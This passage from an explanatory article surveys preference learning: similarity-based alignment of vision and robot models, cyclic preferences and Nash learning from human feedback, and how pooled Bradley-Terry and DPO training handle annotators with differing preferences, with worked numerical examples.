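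They also tested the models on pictures that differ from the training examples. In the BREEDS tests, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every model on all four BREEDS tests. It also raised accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

The training didn't help every model on every test. The preprint of the study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), reports that SigLIP models got slightly worse at recognising corrupted images and artistic renditions such as sketches and sculptures. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, still improved on most of the one-shot and BREEDS tests, but on the other robustness tests the effect was negligible or harmful. Better models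 may have less to gain from this kind of training.

### How much of this comes from people

AligNet's success doesn't by itself show that the human answers were useful, because the student models also copied a strong teacher and trained on carefully chosen triplets. The preprint separates these influences by leaving out parts of the method. Here are the results on coarse triplets for three models.

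| Model | Original | Machine-made triplets, no human data | Linear fit to human data only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained to classify ImageNet | 36% | 56% | 41% | 68% |
| DINOv2 | 57% | 49% | 66% | 69% |
| SigLIP (base size) | 47% | 52% | 68% | 68% |

A linear fit to the human answers gave SigLIP nearly all of its improvement, and ten million further triplets added almost nothing on this measure. SigLIP was trained on a much larger collection than ImageNet, so it probably already contained the relevant distinctions and only needed to give them more weight. The ImageNet classifier gained little from the linear fit and much more from copying the teacher, even when the teacher had learned nothing from the human answers, but it needed the full method to catch up with SigLIP.

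The one-shot results depend less on human data. Students of a teacher without human data did much better than the original models, and fitting the teacher to human data added a small, consistent improvement. Choosing triplets by cluster also did consistently better than drawing them at random. So the improvements in 32 of 40 cases are mainly evidence that a good teacher and well-chosen triplets help, and to a lesser extent that human answers do.

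There is some evidence that students gain from more than copying a stronger model. The original teacher model also improved on BREEDS when the researchers trained it as a student on AligNet. It had no stronger model to copy, so its gain must have come from the human answers or from the choice of triplets.

The human data also changed which pictures the students treated as similar. Without it, ViT-B placed pictures of the same kind of thing further apart, apparently because they differed in colour or style. The researchers picked the 200 pairs of pictures on which the versions of ViT-B with and without human data disagreed most, and asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair was. The ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the version that used human data and −0.12 with the other. However, the instructions told people to judge the content and ignore superficial visual features, which favoured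 the version that used human data. The experiment confirms that AligNet moved the model towards meaning, but it doesn't show that people always judge similarity by meaning.

The machine-made triplets were still needed, because training directly on THINGS nearly always made a model worse at one-shot ImageNet classification. Direct training was also less effective than AligNet even at predicting THINGS choices.

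### Features first, preferences second

SIRL, short for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning, applies the same kind of question to robots. A person watches three movements of a robot arm and picks the two that are most alike. A neural network φ turns each movement into a short vector, and *d* is the squared distance between two vectors. If the person pairs movements 1 and 2 and leaves out movement 3, the loss is

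max(0, *d*(1, 2) − *d*(1, 3) + α) + max(0, *d*(1, 2) − *d*(2, 3) + α).

This is a contrastive loss, which pulls similar items together and pushes dissimilar ones apart. Each term corresponds to one of the two inequalities in an odd-one-out choice, with a margin α. If α is 1 and the distances are *d*(1, 2) = 2, *d*(1, 3) = 2.5 and *d*(2, 3) = 4, the first term is 0.5 and the second is zero. Movement 3 is already far enough from movement 2, so training only has to move it farther from movement 1 or bring movements 1 and 2 closer together.

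After training φ on the similarity answers, the designers freeze it. They then ask preference questions and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model that takes φ's vector as input. For a new user, they need to fit only a new reward model on the same features.

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL in 2023 with simulated people, on a small grid world and a simulated arm with seven joints. Each arm movement consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated people cared about only four features: the arm's height above the table, whether it held the cup upright, and its distances from a laptop and a person. With 1,000 similarity answers, SIRL recovered these features better than the alternatives, and the reward models built on it predicted new preferences better. With only 100 answers on the arm, it did no better than an untrained network.

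Networks that had learned their features from preferences often did worse than a network with random, untrained features. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned features that merely accompanied the preferred movements, and that a wrong set of features is harder to build on than none. But the simulated people answered similarity questions by measuring distance in exactly the four features that determined their preferences, so the simulation couldn't show whether real people judge similarity this way.

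Ten real people then each answered 100 similarity questions and 100 preference questions, with only two features involved. SIRL's features were twice as good as random ones at predicting the true features. The learned rewards were also more accurate, although the advantage was much smaller than in simulation. Features learned from nine people worked about as well for the tenth, which suggests that designers could collect similarity answers from a crowd and ask each user only the preference questions.

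This evidence is encouraging but limited. Most of the participants had a technical background, the researchers had told them which two features mattered, and the study compared SIRL only with random features. Some participants also struggled to weigh the two features against each other, which the question requires them to do. To say whether a movement 10 centimetres higher is more like the original than one 20 centimetres nearer the laptop, a person has to decide how much each difference matters, and what she wants at the moment may influence that decision. Similarity answers may therefore reflect preferences more than the method assumes.

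Later work has kept SIRL's order of learning a representation before a reward more often than it has kept SIRL's similarity questions. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) follows this order for tasks in which the context changes how features such as the distance to a stove affect the reward, and compares it with learning the features from the preferences of up to 50 simulated people. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) learns shared features from many users' unlabelled movements, freezes them, and fits a separate reward for each group of users, because any one user's labels are too few and too noisy. It acknowledges that unlabelled movements don't indicate which features to keep, which is the information SIRL's questions were meant to supply. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot instead identifies which features a person's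 demonstrations have left unclear and asks for more demonstrations of those, which improved the learned rewards in simulation.

### What a similarity space leaves out

Even good features don't determine what a user wants. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) models each user's reward as a sum of a movement's features with user-specific weights, and learns the weights from rankings of robot behaviour. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses every preference but leaves every similarity answer unchanged, so a user who wants the mug near her laptop and one who wants it far away can have exactly the same similarity space. Similarly, AligNet can teach a model that a kitchen knife belongs with a fork, but not whether a robot should hand the knife to a child.

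Similarity can also hide a difference that people care about. Two drafts of a reply that differ by one corrected typo will lie at almost the same point in a similarity space, so most reward models built on that space will give them almost the same score. Nearly all annotators would still choose the corrected draft. If the designers have frozen the space, later preference answers can't move the two drafts apart.

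## The view that comparisons need no single score

On this view, the learner should predict people's comparisons directly, because people supply comparisons and the learner adds the scores. The comparisons may fit a ranking, but the learner shouldn't assume one in advance. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) therefore aimed to learn, for every pair of replies, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other.

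### A cycle that scores can't represent

Suppose people prefer *A* to *B* 70% of the time, *B* to *C* 70% of the time, and *C* to *A* 70% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 70% win rate means a score gap of 0.85, so *A* would have to score 0.85 more than *B*, *B* 0.85 more than *C*, and *C* 0.85 more than *A*. No scores can meet all three conditions, because score differences around a loop always add up to zero, whatever network computes the scores. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) make the same argument with win rates of two thirds in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

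A learner can still look for the scores that fit best. Suppose each pair is compared ten times, and *A* wins seven times against *B* and three times against *C*, so that it wins ten of its twenty trials, as do *B* and *C*. All three get the same score because they have the same number of wins, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The fitted model therefore loses the preferences in the data and gives the same scores as if people had tossed a coin for every answer.

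Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley-Terry training always finds the score model closest to the true win rates, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the pairs that people compared. In the 70% cycle, the best score model has a loss of 0.69 per comparison, while a model that predicted the true win rates would have a loss of 0.61.

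Because the average covers only the pairs people compared, the scores also depend on how often each pair came up. If people compare *A* with *B* a hundred times and the other pairs ten times each, with the percentages unchanged, the best-fitting scores rank *A* first, *C* second and *B* last. The model then predicts that *A* beats *C* and *C* beats *B*, each 59% of the time, although people prefer *C* to *A* and *B* to *C*. As Munos and colleagues point out, a model that predicts each pair separately would learn the same win rates from either sample, given enough data.

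Dong and colleagues show that a network that distinguishes more replies can capture more of the real differences between them, but it also has more comparisons to reconcile, and some of these may form cycles. On data sets about jokes, sushi and chatbot replies, the total loss was often lowest when the network used an intermediate number of features to describe each item.

### Predicting pairs directly

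A general preference model takes a prompt and two replies and predicts the probability that people prefer one reply to the other. The two probabilities for a pair must add up to 100%, but the prediction for one pair doesn't constrain the prediction for another, so the model can learn 70% for all three pairs in the cycle.

The simplest design is a language model that reads both replies and picks one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, object that its prediction depends on which reply comes first, even if the designers shuffle the order during training. They instead give each reply its own vector. With two numbers per reply, (*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) and (*a*ⱼ, *b*ⱼ), the log-odds that reply *i* beats reply *j* are

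*s*(*i*, *j*) = *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ.

Swapping the replies reverses the sign, so the predicted preference doesn't depend on which reply is listed first. The formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from *i* to *j*. If *A*, *B* and *C* lie 120° apart on a circle of radius 1, *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*, each with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. If every reply's vector instead has the form (*r*, 1), the formula reduces to *r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Vectors with more dimensions add up several such terms, and with enough dimensions they can represent any set of win rates.

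### A game between two policies

Without scores, a policy has no reward to maximise. Munos and colleagues replace the reward with a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the preference model acts as judge. A policy's payoff is the probability that its reply wins. The goal is the policy π that does best against its most damaging opponent π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

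When both sides play such a policy, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

In the 70% cycle, suppose a policy gives *A*, *B* and *C* with probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. An opponent that always gives *C* wins 70% of the time against *A*, 30% against *B* and 50% against another *C*. Doing this for each option gives the opponent's win rate:

- Always *A*: 0.5 + 0.2(*b* − *c*)
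- Always *B*: 0.5 + 0.2(*c* − *a*)
- Always *C*: 0.5 + 0.2(*a* − *b*)

To keep all three rates at or below 50%, the policy needs *b* ≤ *c*, *c* ≤ *a* and *a* ≤ *b*, so it must give each option a third of the time. Each of these opponents then wins exactly half the time. An opponent that mixes options gets an average of the three rates, which is also 50%, so no opponent beats this policy more than half the time.

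The equilibrium is also less sensitive to small changes in the data. If *A*'s win rate over *B* rises to 71%, a Bradley-Terry model scores *A* slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximises the score always gives *A*. At 69%, it always gives *B*. In both cases, the equilibrium keeps every share within about one percentage point of a third. Munos and colleagues show the same contrast in a cycle that arises from pooling the preferences of three types of people.

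Win rate in the game and average score can rank two policies differently even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose three replies have scores of 5, 1 and 0. A policy that gives the best reply a quarter of the time and the worst one otherwise averages 1.25, while a policy that always gives the middle reply averages 1. But the first policy wins only 45% of their contests, because a win counts the same however large the gap in scores.

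### From dueling bandits to language models

The idea of a mixed winner comes from research on dueling bandits, a problem that Yue and colleagues set out in 2009. A learner tries to find the best option by repeatedly picking two and seeing which one wins. A search engine, for example, can blend two rankings of the same results and see which ranking's links a user clicks. Most early methods assumed that some option, known as a Condorcet winner, beats every other, but the 70% cycle has no such option.

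Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed looking for a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any option. They named it the von Neumann winner, after the mathematician whose minimax theorem guarantees that one always exists. If one option beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the von Neumann winner always picks it.

They also wanted a winner that wouldn't change when the list contained duplicates. If someone adds an exact copy of *B* to the cycle, *A* faces two opponents it usually beats, and its average win rate rises from 50% to 57%, while *C*'s falls to 43%. A learner that ranks options by average win rate would put *A* first just because of the copy. According to Dong and colleagues, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks options the same way, so a reward model has this weakness too. In the von Neumann winner, *A* and *C*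 keep a third each and the two copies of *B* share the remaining third.

According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Wang and colleagues applied the game to reinforcement learning from preferences in 2023. Munos and colleagues developed a version that keeps the policy close to its starting model, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* applied that version to language models. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used the same kind of solution, under the name Minimax Winner, for continuous control tasks.

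### How self-play approximates the equilibrium

A language model can produce too many replies for the game to be solved by algebra, so the learner has to approach the equilibrium through repeated play. The obvious method, switching each time to the policy that most often beats the current one, may never settle. In the cycle, it keeps moving from *A* to *C* to *B* and back to *A*.

One solution is fictitious play, in which each new policy is the best response to the average of all the earlier ones. The current policy still changes, but the share of time spent on each option approaches a third. Dudík and colleagues use a related method called sparring, in which two copies of a learning algorithm play each other. Over many rounds, each copy is guaranteed to do almost as well as the best fixed policy would have against the same opponent. If one copy's average play had a serious weakness, some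 fixed policy would exploit it, so the other copy would win more than half the time. But the same guarantee keeps the first copy from losing that often, so both averages must be close to the equilibrium.

An average of past policies is impractical for a large language model, because the developer would have to store them all. Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD. Its opponent is a blend of the current policy and the starting model, made by multiplying their probabilities after raising each to a power. In each step:

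1. The current policy and the blended opponent each reply to a prompt.
2. The preference model estimates the probability that the policy's reply wins.
3. Training makes that reply more likely if the estimate is above 50% and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Munos and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting with a separate probability for every reply, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included. Its divergence from that equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of steps.

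Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarising text, with the language model PaLM 2 as judge. The best version gave the starting model a weight of 12.5% in the blend. It beat all thirteen other models in the test, winning 60% of comparisons against one trained by ordinary RLHF. Pure self-play won 49% against the RLHF model, and a policy trained only to beat the starting model won 15%. They didn't claim that their approach was superior, because the two pipelines relied on different learned models and they hadn't tuned the settings carefully. The judge was also a language model, so the test doesn't show whether people would have preferred the summaries.

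### The costs

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of replies. Comparing every pair among 100 replies takes 4,950 runs of the preference model, while scoring them takes 100 runs of a reward model. Zhang and colleagues' vectors avoid most of this extra computation, since the network processes each reply once and the formula for each pair takes little compute.

Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles of preferences from replies that had separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of these preferences, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50% and 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three preferences in a cycle right, so the best Bradley-Terry model came close to the 67% limit. The test confirms that a model that uses vectors can learn cycles, but it doesn't show whether ordinary feedback contains any.

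On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, using vectors instead of scores raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. After three rounds of training, chatbots trained with vectors won more comparisons against GPT-4-turbo than those trained with scores in all four setups. But their replies were 17% to 65% longer, and once the evaluation corrected for length, they did worse than the score-trained chatbots in all four.

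Choosing among replies at random may also be unwanted. The equilibrium is unbeaten only on average over its random choices. Whichever reply a user receives, 70% of people would have preferred one of the others. Variety may suit a request for a short story, but a patient who asks about a dose should get the same answer every time. Because the game compares replies only with one another, three bad replies in a cycle produce the same equilibrium as three good ones.

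### Splitting the ranking from the cycle

Any table of win rates can contain both a ranking and a cycle, so a learner doesn't have to choose between them. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) divides preferences into a linear part, which comes from scores, and a cyclic part. In the earlier example, *A* beats *B* 80% of the time, *B* beats *C* 70% of the time, and *A* beats *C* only 60% of the time. The log-odds around the loop from *A* to *B* to *C* and back to *A* add up to 1.83. The sum would be zero if the win rates came from scores alone, so each pair gets a third of the 1.83 as its cyclic part.

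| Pair | Observed log-odds | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* over *B* | 1.39 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| *B* over *C* | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| *C* over *A* | −0.41 | −1.02 | 0.61 |

The ranked part alone, like the Bradley-Terry fit to these results, gives the right order but gets all three win rates wrong. Adding the cyclic part corrects them. Preferences can therefore have a substantial cyclic part and still form a clear order.

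Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, build this split into a network that gives each reply both a score and a vector. The log-odds for a pair are the difference in scores plus a term computed from the vectors. They argue that vectors alone represent a clear winner poorly. With two numbers per vector, a reply beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it on the circle. The three members of a cycle never fit within half a turn, so no fourth reply can beat them all. Vectors with more numbers solve this case, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed vector size, some cycle is large enough that no other reply can beat all its members. Adding a separate score solves the problem, because a large enough lead in score outweighs the vector term.

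The three designs were compared on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of several replies. With the small language model, scores alone got 55.9%, the best vector model 56.4%, and the combination 57.6%. With the larger one, scores and vectors tied at 70.1% and the combination reached 71.0%. These gains are small, and the large advantage vectors had with the small model on the original RewardBench almost disappeared.

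For training a chatbot, Huang and colleagues emphasise the ranked part at first and bring in the cyclic part gradually. In the third round, with preference models built on the small language model, their chatbot won 46.8% of comparisons on a set of difficult prompts, as judged by GPT models. A chatbot trained with scores alone won 40.9%, and one trained with vectors alone won 42.1%. The split between the ranked and cyclic parts was imperfect, so the improvement doesn't measure how cyclic people's preferences are. The vectors should have averaged zero but didn't, and Huang and colleagues concede that the vectors may have captured some of the ranking.

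### A Markov chain over answers

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, criticise the game as too pessimistic, since it prepares a policy for the worst possible opponent and a chatbot's user isn't an opponent. They propose moving at random from each reply towards replies that people prefer to it. The chance of moving from *x* to *y* is proportional to

μ(*y*) e^*U*(*x*, *y*),

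where μ(*y*) is the probability that the starting model produces *y*, and *U*(*x*, *y*) measures how strongly people prefer *y* to *x*. The process is a Markov chain, meaning that each move depends only on the current reply.

Suppose the starting model produces *A*, *B* and *C* equally often, and *U* is the log-odds. From *A*, the chain has a 62% probability of moving to *C*, 27% of staying at *A* and 11% of moving to *B*. The same pattern holds from the other two options, so in the long run the chain spends a third of its time on each. In this symmetric case, the chain reaches the same distribution as the game's equilibrium without needing an opponent.

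If scores explain the preferences completely, the chain's chance of moving to a reply does not depend on the current reply. The chain then reaches its final distribution in one step, and this is the policy that RLHF would produce from the same scores. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part is small, the first step approximately matches RLHF with each reply's average preference as its reward. The second step adds the main correction for cycles, and later steps change little. A corresponding procedure for the game behaves the same way. This suggests that two rounds of training may capture most of the benefit if the preferences are nearly a ranking.

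### The case for keeping scores

Defenders of scores can reply that scores take little compute and are easy to inspect. An engineer can sort a million replies by score, read the ones at the top and bottom, and reject anything below a threshold. A pairwise model produces a number for every pair of replies, and when the comparisons form a cycle, the replies in it can't be sorted from best to worst.

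Scores also lose no information when the data contain no cyclic part, and the designer of a data set can sometimes ensure this. Pukdee and colleagues show that if the preferred and rejected replies to each prompt come independently from a "good" source and a "bad" one, a Bradley-Terry model can represent every win rate exactly. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the good source to its probability under the bad one. Some synthetic data sets come close to this design.

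Weak cycles also do little harm to prediction. In a cycle with win rates of 55%, using scores adds about 0.005 to the loss per comparison, a sixteenth of what it adds in the 70% cycle. With limited data, a model that can represent cycles may even predict worse than one that uses scores, as Elo's results on games suggest. This is less of a problem for the vector models, which learn from the text of the replies and so don't have to estimate every pair separately.

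Whether scores are sufficient therefore depends on how common and how strong cycles are in people's actual preferences. Collecting more answers wouldn't help a reward model fit a strong cycle, because even with the exact win rates it would still predict 50% for every pair.

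## The view that disagreement comes from people with different preferences

On this view, each annotator may have a consistent ranking, and conflicts appear only when a learner pools answers from people whose rankings differ. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies *A*, *B*, *C*, the other 40% rank them *B*, *C*, *A*, and nobody makes a mistake. If they compare each pair equally often, the pooled results are as follows.

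| Reply | Win rates against the other two | Average win rate | Average rank | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A* | 60% (*B*), 60% (*C*) | 60% | 1.8 | 1.24 |
| *B* | 40% (*A*), 100% (*C*) | 70% | 1.6 | 1.55 |
| *C* | 40% (*A*), 0% (*B*) | 20% | 2.6 | 0 |

*A* would win a majority vote against either alternative. But 40% of annotators rank it last, while everyone ranks *B* first or second, so *B* has the better average rank. The Bradley-Terry model also puts *B* first. It predicts that *A* beats *B* only 42% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer *A* to *B*.

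### Why pooled scores follow a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited answers and equally sampled pairs, Bradley-Terry scores always rank items by their average win rates, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count. This happens because fitting matches each item's predicted wins to its actual wins, and the model always predicts more wins for the item with the higher score.

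Shah and Wainwright's counting rule ranks items in the same way, and it gives the right order if everyone shares one hidden score. When people differ, whether *B* should come first depends on how strong their preferences are. Suppose the majority values *A*, *B* and *C* at 3, 2 and 0, and the minority values them at 0, 3 and 2. *B* has the highest average value, 2.4 against 1.8 for *A*. If the values are 10, 1 and 0 for the majority and 0, 2 and 1 for the minority, *A* has the highest average, 6 against 1.4 for *B*. The annotators give the same answers in both cases, so no learner can determine from them which reply has the higher average.

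Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Training on all users' pooled preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly but could deprive the others of their chance to afford college. The pooled ranking of replies matches the ranking by average preference if people's departures from the average are independent and equally spread for every reply, but mismatches arise when some replies divide people more than others.

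*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO also follows the Borda count, so its results depend on which replies the developers sample, no matter how much data they collect. In the 60–40 example, suppose they draw both replies in each comparison at random, with *A* and *B* equally common. *B* comes first if *C* makes up more than a fifth of the replies, and *A* comes first if *C* makes up less.

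Shirali and colleagues also show that pooling can favour a compromise that nobody strongly prefers. In their example, a third of people strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries both have a higher average value than medium ones, but medium ones beat each of them by 50.3% to 49.7%, so DPO ranks medium first.

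The Borda count also rewards dishonest answers. If the 60% majority pretended to rank the replies *A*, *C*, *B*, the average win rate of *B* would fall from 70% to 40%, and *A* would come first.

### How pooling creates cycles

Majority preferences can form a cycle only if there are at least three groups of consistent people, because with two, the larger group decides every vote. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example, in which a third of people rank the replies *A*, *B*, *C*, a third rank them *B*, *C*, *A*, and a third rank them *C*, *A*, *B*. Two thirds then prefer *A* to *B*, two thirds prefer *B* to *C*, and two thirds prefer *C* to *A*, although no individual's preferences form a cycle.

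With three replies, such cycles are uncommon. When Liu and colleagues chose the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the resulting populations had one. Adding replies gives more sets of three in which a cycle can occur. Ten replies contain 120 such sets, and a hundred contain 161,700. Liu and colleagues prove that, with three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of replies grows. The theorem is about adding replies, although Dong and colleagues describe the result as an effect of adding annotators.

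The theorem assumes that annotators' rankings are random, with either every ranking equally likely or the rankings following the Plackett-Luce model, with the strengths of the replies kept within fixed limits. In the Plackett-Luce case, the win rates for the whole population follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and so contain no cycles. The theorem's cycles come from asking only a few people. For a fixed set of replies with unequal strengths, they would disappear as more people answered. The result therefore gives good reason to expect cycles when a small panel judges many replies, but it doesn't show that majorities in a large population are cyclic.

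One cycle among thousands of poor replies would hardly matter for training, but Liu and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumptions, a reply that beats every other by a majority becomes rare as the number of replies grows. With three annotators, the probability that such a reply exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of replies, so a hundred times as many replies make it about ten times less likely.

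### Methods that represent differences between people

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each reply's single score with a distribution of scores. In one version, a network predicts a mean and a spread for each reply. Thurstone's equation, with uncorrelated fluctuations, then converts these into win rates. The spread can represent differences between people as well as one person's wavering. If *A*'s mean score is one point higher than the other reply's, *A* wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5 and 64% of the time when both are 2.

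They tested this on a data set in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which criterion the annotators had used. When they trained the model on each half separately, the text of the replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. For the combined data, the figure was only 53%, so the method detected that information was missing.

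A cautious developer can then rate a reply by the low end of its distribution. The researchers tried this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25% of cases. A distributional model that scored each reply by its 1st percentile did so in 13%. With this scoring, it judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The reduction in harmful choices depended on scoring by the low percentile, because the same model preferred the harmful reply in 32% of cases when it used the average score.

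Other methods sort annotators into hidden types. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) adapts DPO to train one language model per type by expectation-maximisation. The algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each annotator is to belong to each type and retraining each type's model with the annotators weighted by those probabilities. Suppose two types are equally common, and an annotator gives three answers that each have a probability of 80% under one type's model and 40% under the other's. The annotator belongs to the better-fitting type with probability 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³), or about 89%.

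A learner that allows enough types of people can treat any error as somebody's preference. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes minimizing both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices.

A developer who wants one chatbot for everyone still has to combine the types. Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret, meaning the most that any type loses compared with its own ideal policy. With the values of 3, 2 and 0 for the majority and 0, 3 and 2 for the minority, the minority loses 3 points if the chatbot always gives *A*, and the majority loses 1 if it always gives *B*. If it gives *A* a quarter of the time and *B* otherwise, each group loses 0.75.

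Shirali and colleagues prefer to maximise the average value across people. To learn this average, they propose asking every type of person about the same pair and keeping only the unanimous answers. Suppose one type scores *A* two points above *B* and another scores it one point below. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, both choose *A* 24% of the time and both choose *B* 9% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is e^(2 − 1), so unanimous answers reveal the sum of the two gaps and therefore their average. But the learner has to discard the rest of the data, about two-thirds in this example. They prove that no method of this direct kind can use the discarded answers and still be sure of finding the best policy.

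Personal reward models give each user their own parameters, often weights on shared features, as in the robot studies. A designer can reduce the data needed by describing each user as a blend of a few typical users, which leaves only a few numbers to estimate for each new user.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a network to infer a new person's weights from a few comparisons without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer network remains biased for some people however many comparisons it is given, and they correct the bias by adding response times. Their proof concerns the network, although they present the failure as a limit of pairwise answers. If one person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, ordinary maximum likelihood will recover that person's weights from enough varied comparisons.

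### What anonymous pairs can't reveal

Single pairwise answers from different people are not enough to find types or fit personal models. In a polarised population, half the people might rank three replies *A*, *B*, *C* and the other half *C*, *B*, *A*. In a mixed population, all six rankings might be equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both, so if each person answers only one question, no amount of data can distinguish the two populations. The answers give only three percentages, one for each pair, but the shares of the six rankings have five unknowns.

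Asking people to rank all three replies distinguishes the two populations, because nobody in the polarised population puts *B* first, but a third of the mixed population does. Chidambaram and colleagues prove more generally that binary comparisons can't identify hidden preferences if each user supplies limited data, even with infinitely many users. Rankings of three or more replies can, even if the rankings are incomplete. According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, MIT researchers similarly proved that pairs alone carry no information about correlations, such as whether people who like one reply also tend to like another. Teams that collect rankings and then split them into anonymous pairs therefore discard the information they need to find types.

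A ranking doesn't show whether the same person would give it again. If *A* beats *B* by 60 to 40, 60% of people may always choose *A* and the rest always *B*, or everyone may choose *A* 60% of the time. Two different people disagree 48% of the time in either case. But if each person answers twice, people in the first case never contradict themselves, while people in the second do so 48% of the time. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that the gap between the rate at which people disagree with each other and the rate at which they contradict themselves measures how much of the conflict comes from lasting differences between people. They also prove that measuring how often people have no preference requires an option to decline or declare a tie. Their tests used simulated data, and the method assumes that people don't remember and repeat their earlier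 answer.

### How much people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotators' judgements from two data sets of chatbot replies, for which only aggregate judgements had previously been available. They counted a pair of replies as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. Three of the researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of the disagreement, often more than one per pair.

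| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of replies | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Compare the two replies | Score each reply from 1 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Cause: length or detail | 38% | 44% |
| Cause: format | 20% | 32% |
| Cause: unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Cause: errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. Their examples show that a reasonable person could prefer either reply. However, they inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators or repeating the questions, and a person's preference for long or short answers may change from day to day. The study is therefore stronger evidence that annotators weren't careless than that their preferences differ in lasting ways.

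Standard reward models failed to pick out the diverging pairs. Bradley-Terry models, with a small gap in scores taken as the sign of disagreement, distinguished a diverging pair from one on which people agreed 44% to 49% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. Models that predicted a mean and a spread reached 62% on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy at predicting preferences. A model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. The text of two replies therefore gives some indication of whether people will disagree about them, but not a strong one.

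Data sets that cover many countries and record who gave each answer allow a more direct comparison of people. PRISM (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) contains feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used PRISM and PluriHarms, a data set of harm ratings, to study how consistent annotators were. They report that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some apparent differences in values may therefore come from annotators who answer inconsistently.

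### Different preferences or different questions

Two people who each answer consistently may still disagree only because they understood the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. Repeating the question won't reveal this, because each annotator will apply their own interpretation again.

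A distribution of scores won't show whether disagreement comes from different preferences or different instructions. The hidden influence that Siththaranjan and colleagues' model detected in the combined data was the instruction to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. The same annotator could have followed both instructions faithfully and appeared to hold two different sets of values.

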